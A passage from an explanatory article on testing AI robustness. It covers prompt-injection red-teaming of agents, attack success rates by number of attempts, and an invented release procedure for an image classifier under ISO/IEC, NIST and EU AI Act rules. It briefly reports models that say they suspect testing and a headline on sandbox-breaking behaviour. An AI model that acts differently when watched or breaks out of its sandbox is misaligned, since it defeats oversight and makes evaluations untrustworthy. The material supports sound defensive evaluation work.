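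Unlike a fixed attack program, this attacker gets stronger when it is built on a stronger language model, so the test can keep pace with the agent. The internal attacker also has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. This should help it find weaknesses first, but an outsider needs only one attack that the internal attacker missed. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it.

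### One attempt or a hundred

An attack's success rate can depend more on the number of attempts allowed than on the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's model with strong prompt injections in late 2025. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

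If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99% of the time. The observed rate for a hundred attempts was 63%, so the weakness was uneven. Some targets failed quickly, while more than a third withstood all hundred attempts. The single-attempt figure doesn't show this variation, and it is the wrong measure of the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

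Results improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for the later Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model was the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5 because the tests have changed. Anthropic also showed on a new benchmark that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6.

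No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios either. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and that bound would apply only to the attackers in the test. The headline that this result may have solved the problem therefore goes too far.

The September results are for a whole system, because Anthropic included Fable 5.1's fallback in its injection tests. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Testing the whole system is right for users of the product, but the results may not hold for Fable 5.1 on its own or with a different fallback.

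Progress against injections did not extend to every other attack. The same underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though safety instructions in Anthropic's own app made such answers less frequent. It refused 85.7% of malicious computer tasks, while Opus 5 refused 93.8%. A developer who needs a model to resist both planted instructions and malicious users has to train and test for both.

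Language models also present a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because they sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model can tell a test from real use and responds differently, a larger test of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

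### Fixed releases and repairs

In its experiment, Redwood wanted a classifier that would never fail, because it had in mind uses where a single failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI, in the Atlas update, assumes that some attacks will succeed and tries to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can use them.

The theorem that bounds successful attacks on an updated model gives little support for relying on repair after release, because language models do not meet its conditions. No language model comes close to perfect robustness in published tests. A user may never notice that an agent followed a planted instruction, and one planted web page can reach many users before the model is updated. Retraining on new attacks can also make a model vulnerable to old ones again.

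A developer with an internal attacker is better off than in the theorem's situation in one respect, because it learns as much from a successful attack in a simulator as from a real one, and the simulated attack harms nobody. OpenAI can also imitate techniques it sees outsiders use and add them to the same training. Google DeepMind runs its attack programs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, which helps show whether a new version has lost protection that an older one had. In the documented case, Google DeepMind's adversarial training reached users with the next model, Gemini 2.5, whereas OpenAI updated the agent inside an existing product.

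Developers can change the safeguards around a model faster than the model itself, though not every change makes an attack harder. Fable's classifiers block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research, including some harmless ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at its launch. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about a further 55% in early testing of Fable 5.2, with a larger fall in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. A classifier that blocks less may be more accurate or merely more lenient, and finding out which requires fresh attacks on the new version.

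Limits on what an agent may do give some protection even when training and repair have failed. For example, an agent without access to a user's bank account cannot empty it, however persuasive the planted text is. Atlas users can run the agent without access to their accounts, and it is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Shi and colleagues recommend going further, with systems such as CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted and builds the protection around it.

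## A release procedure, step by step

A developer who releases a fixed model has to judge it beforehand, and the order of the steps affects how far the results can be trusted. An attack used to tune the model is a poor final test of it, and a developer who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can make any model pass. The procedure below is for an image classifier and uses an invented example with invented figures. An online marketplace wants a program that sorts sellers' photographs into ten product categories, and it expects some sellers to alter photographs to get banned goods into a harmless category.

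### Write the threat model and the claim

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings make a good checklist for a threat model. The marketplace fills them in like this:

```
stage        after release, by altering inputs
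goal         any wrong category
capability   change each pixel value by at most 4/255
knowledge    the complete design and all the weights
```

The taxonomy also covers attacks on training data and on models from outside suppliers. The procedure below does not test for those, so the marketplace trains its own network and controls access to its data.

The limit of 4/255 should be based on what sellers are likely to do, not on what the model can withstand. Before fixing the limit, people should check that the original labels still fit a sample of altered photographs. A seller can also crop or rotate a photograph, and the claim will not cover that.

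The developer then writes down the claim it wants to make and the result that would justify it. Running an attack program is enough to support a claim about that program, but a claim that robust accuracy is above some level requires proofs. The marketplace's staff already inspect many uploads, so the marketplace decides that 95% confidence in a robust accuracy of at least 35% is enough for release, though it would like to advertise 50%.

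A draft standard by ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, also requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and to justify them in writing. The draft is Part 3 of the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. A developer who cannot set a threshold at the start must set one during development, based on a baseline measurement.

### Split the data

The marketplace has 60,000 labelled photographs. It uses 45,000 for training and 5,000 for tuning, and someone outside the training team keeps the other 10,000 for the final test. With 10,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error on any measured share is at most one percentage point, compared with up to about three points with 1,000.

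The marketplace splits the photographs by seller because one seller's pictures of the same item can be almost identical. The draft standard recommends making test sets as independent of the training data as is practical. The final set contains only one photograph per seller because the confidence intervals assume independent inputs. The results therefore apply to a random photograph from a new seller. If the developer adds generated images to the training data, the image generator must not have been trained on the final set.

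### Choose the attackers

The training attacker has to be fast enough to run on every batch, so the marketplace uses PGD with ten steps. For tuning, it uses a longer PGD attack with several restarts. It keeps AutoAttack out of training and tuning because AutoAttack includes other losses and a gradient-free search.

A reserved attacker gives some evidence of protection against attacks not used in training, but it can only represent attacks that already exist. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini lacked such evidence.

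Reserving the best attack means tuning with a weaker one, which may not reveal that the network has lost its robustness. A developer with enough resources should therefore tune with two dissimilar attacks and keep a third in reserve.

### Train, choose a version and freeze it

The marketplace saves 40 versions of the network during training and keeps the one that does best against the tuning attack on the 5,000 tuning photographs. Its score is probably too high, because the choice favours versions that happened to do well on those photographs. If all 40 versions had a true score of 66% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 1.4 points too high on average. Versions from the same training run make many of the same errors, so the real bias is probably smaller, but the only way to remove it is to score the chosen version on new photographs.

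The developer then freezes everything that affects the answers, including the weights, the code that resizes photographs, the number format and the software that runs the network. Any compression to make the network smaller or faster has to happen first. Others can later use a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, to check that the released model is the one the developer tested.

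### Attack the frozen model

The developer attacks the final photographs first with the training attacker and then with the reserved one. They also check for signs of gradient masking.

People who did not build the model then design an attack for it. They should get the weights, the training code, the results of all earlier attacks, enough time, and a reward for each new failure they find in the model. They can also use AI agents, which are cheap to run. The record should state how many people worked on the attack, for how long and with how much computing power, because a failed attack by one person in an afternoon is weak evidence that the model is robust.

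In the example, the outside team develops its attack on the tuning photographs and runs it unchanged on the final ones. The developer pools the results, so a photograph counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

The developer may later try more attacks on the same 10,000 photographs. Each new success lowers the number of survivors towards the number of truly robust photographs, but never below it, so the upper limit on robust accuracy remains valid however many attacks the developer tries. Once the developer changes the model in response to the results, that limit no longer holds, and the developer needs a new final set to test the repaired model.

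### Certify the survivors

A verifier cannot prove a photograph safe if an attack has succeeded on it, so the developer saves time by attacking first and verifying only the photographs on which the attack fails. In the example, the attack fails on 6,100 photographs. With a limit of 600 seconds each, verifying them takes at most about 1,020 hours on one machine, compared with 1,670 hours for the full set.

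It is still worth running the verifier on a few hundred photographs that the developer has already attacked successfully. If it certifies any of them, either the verifier has a bug or it analysed a different network from the one the developer attacked. The verifier must also allow for rounding in the released network.

If almost no photograph gets a certificate, which is common after ordinary PGD training, the developer can report only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A developer whose claim depends on certificates should therefore choose, before training, a method that makes the network easier to verify.

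### The invented release report

| Evidence on the 10,000 final photographs | Correct | Share | 95% interval for new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 9,200 | 92% | 91.5% to 92.5% |
| Training attacker | 6,600 | 66% | 65.1% to 66.9% |
| Strongest attacker (all attacks pooled) | 6,100 | 61% | 60.0% to 62.0% |
| Certified | 3,800 | 38% | 37.0% to 39.0% |

The intervals use the standard formula for a share p of n independent inputs, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.61 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.96 percentage points.

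Every photograph is now in one of three groups:

```
3,800   certified: no allowed change fools the model
2,300   undecided: every attack failed, but there is no proof
3,900   fooled: the model is wrong on a known allowed version
```

The fooled group includes the 800 photographs that the model misclassifies even when unaltered. The true robust accuracy on the final set is 38% if all the undecided photographs are vulnerable and 61% if none are.

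```
38%  ≤  true robust accuracy on these photographs  ≤  61%
```

To bound robust accuracy on new photographs, the developer takes the lower end of the interval for certified accuracy and the upper end of the interval for accuracy under attack. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so with 95% confidence the true robust accuracy is between 37.0% and 62.0%. Most of this range comes from the undecided photographs, so even a million test photographs would only narrow it from 25 points to about 23 if the undecided share stayed the same.

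The next table tests some sentences that a developer might want to publish. "Altered" means altered within the threat model.

| Sentence | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "With 95% confidence, the training attacker would fail on 65.1% to 66.9% of new photographs." | Yes | The developer fixed this attacker before the final test |
| "With 95% confidence, at least 37% of new photographs cannot be altered to fool the model." | Yes | The certificates cover every attack method |
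| "The model's robust accuracy is 66%." | No | Other attacks fooled it on 500 more of the test photographs |
| "Attackers can fool the model on at most 39% of photographs." | No | 39% is the lowest possible figure for the test photographs, and the highest is 62% |
| "Robust accuracy is probably about 50%." | No | Nothing shows that half the undecided photographs are safe |
| "At least 37% of photographs are safe from any alteration." | No | The proofs do not cover cropping, rotation or larger pixel changes |

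Another common figure is the success rate among photographs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which here is 3,100 out of 9,200, or 34%. Because the result of the same attacks can be reported as either 34% or 39%, the developer should state which photographs the percentage covers.

These percentages don't measure a determined seller's chance of success. If a seller has five photographs of an item and needs only one to work, a known attack has a 1 − 0.61⁵ chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on at least one. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, which photographs of one item are not, but it shows how much a choice of inputs can help an attacker.

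### Decide and record what would void the claim

The model passes because its lower limit, 37.0%, is above the marketplace's minimum of 35%. A claim of 65% would be false with high confidence, since the upper limit is 62.0%. The marketplace would like to advertise 50%, but that claim is undecided. The developer would need to certify about 1,300 of the 2,300 undecided photographs to support it, or find about 1,200 more successful attacks to refute it.

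The marketplace does not have to release a model that passes. It may decide that a known failure rate of 39% is too high now that it has seen the failures, or that staff should inspect more uploads. But it should not lower the 35% requirement for a model that does not meet it.

The release record should list the events that would invalidate the results, because these events do not all affect the attack results and the certificates in the same way.

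| Event after the test | Effect on the attack results | Effect on the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a stronger attack | The 61% may fall | None, unless the attack fools a certified photograph |
| The developer retrains or compresses the network | Void | Void |
| New hardware or software changes the rounding | The developer must repeat the attacks | Valid only if the proofs allowed for the change |
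| Sellers start to upload different kinds of photographs | The intervals for new photographs no longer apply | The proofs remain valid, but the share for new photographs is unknown |
| Final photographs turn up in the training data | The intervals for new photographs no longer apply | The proofs remain valid, but the share for new photographs is unknown |

Someone has to watch for these events. For networks that do not change after release, ISO/IEC require developers to regularly collect representative data and check it against the original thresholds, and to do so more often where the risk is higher. The marketplace can do this if it runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. A developer who publishes the weights can only warn the people who downloaded them.

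### The ISO/IEC standards

The procedure combines attacks and proofs, which the 24029 series treats in separate parts. Part 1, a 2021 technical report that the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, or mathematical proof techniques. According to Part 2, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some kind of formal analysis. A formal check ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and these outcomes roughly match the three groups of photographs in the invented report.

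Part 3 is the closest of these documents to a release procedure. The draft covers a system's life from first specification to retirement and allows attack tests as a way to measure robustness. It states that statistical methods are not sound, meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of errors, but that they can provide counterexamples. Public comment on the draft ended on 27 March 2026, according to ISO/IEC (2026).

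The draft gives developers too much freedom in how they measure adversarial robustness. It defines the measure as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input and lists FGSM and PGD among the possible methods. It sets no minimum attack strength, so a network with catastrophic overfitting could pass under FGSM and fail under PGD.

Two other measures in the draft can mislead. One estimates how likely a random change is to cause an error, and counts the network as locally robust if that probability is below a critical level. With a critical level of 5%, the two-coordinate model from the first section would count as robust, because it misclassifies only 2.25% of the perturbation set. The other treats confident predictions as a sign of robustness. Scaling up a network's class scores would improve this measure without changing the robust risk.

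A developer can follow the draft's rules on thresholds, data and monitoring, but should require much stronger attacks than it does.

### NIST's taxonomy and Article 15

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, so a developer cannot pass or fail it with either attacks or proofs. It describes attacks, possible defences and the limits of those defences. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application, so the marketplace would still have to choose the 35% figure itself.

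Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for systems that the law classifies as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must include accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

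The article does not mention attack tests or proofs, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. A developer could submit the whole invented report as evidence, but could not tell from the article's present wording whether 38% or 61% was enough.

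The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

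Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whenever the standards appear. Developers may therefore have to comply before an agreed measurement method exists.

A system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amended article leaves open whether retraining the same network against a new attack counts as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

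| Document | Status | Attack tests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard | Treated as complementary | The main method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft standard | Accepted, with no minimum strength | Treated as complementary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

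Article 15 does not apply directly to civil aviation, which has its own safety law. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. For networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition, a developer could submit proofs that cover whole ranges of flight conditions. The developer of a network that reads camera images would have to rely on evidence like that in the invented report, with certificates for individual images and attack results for the rest.
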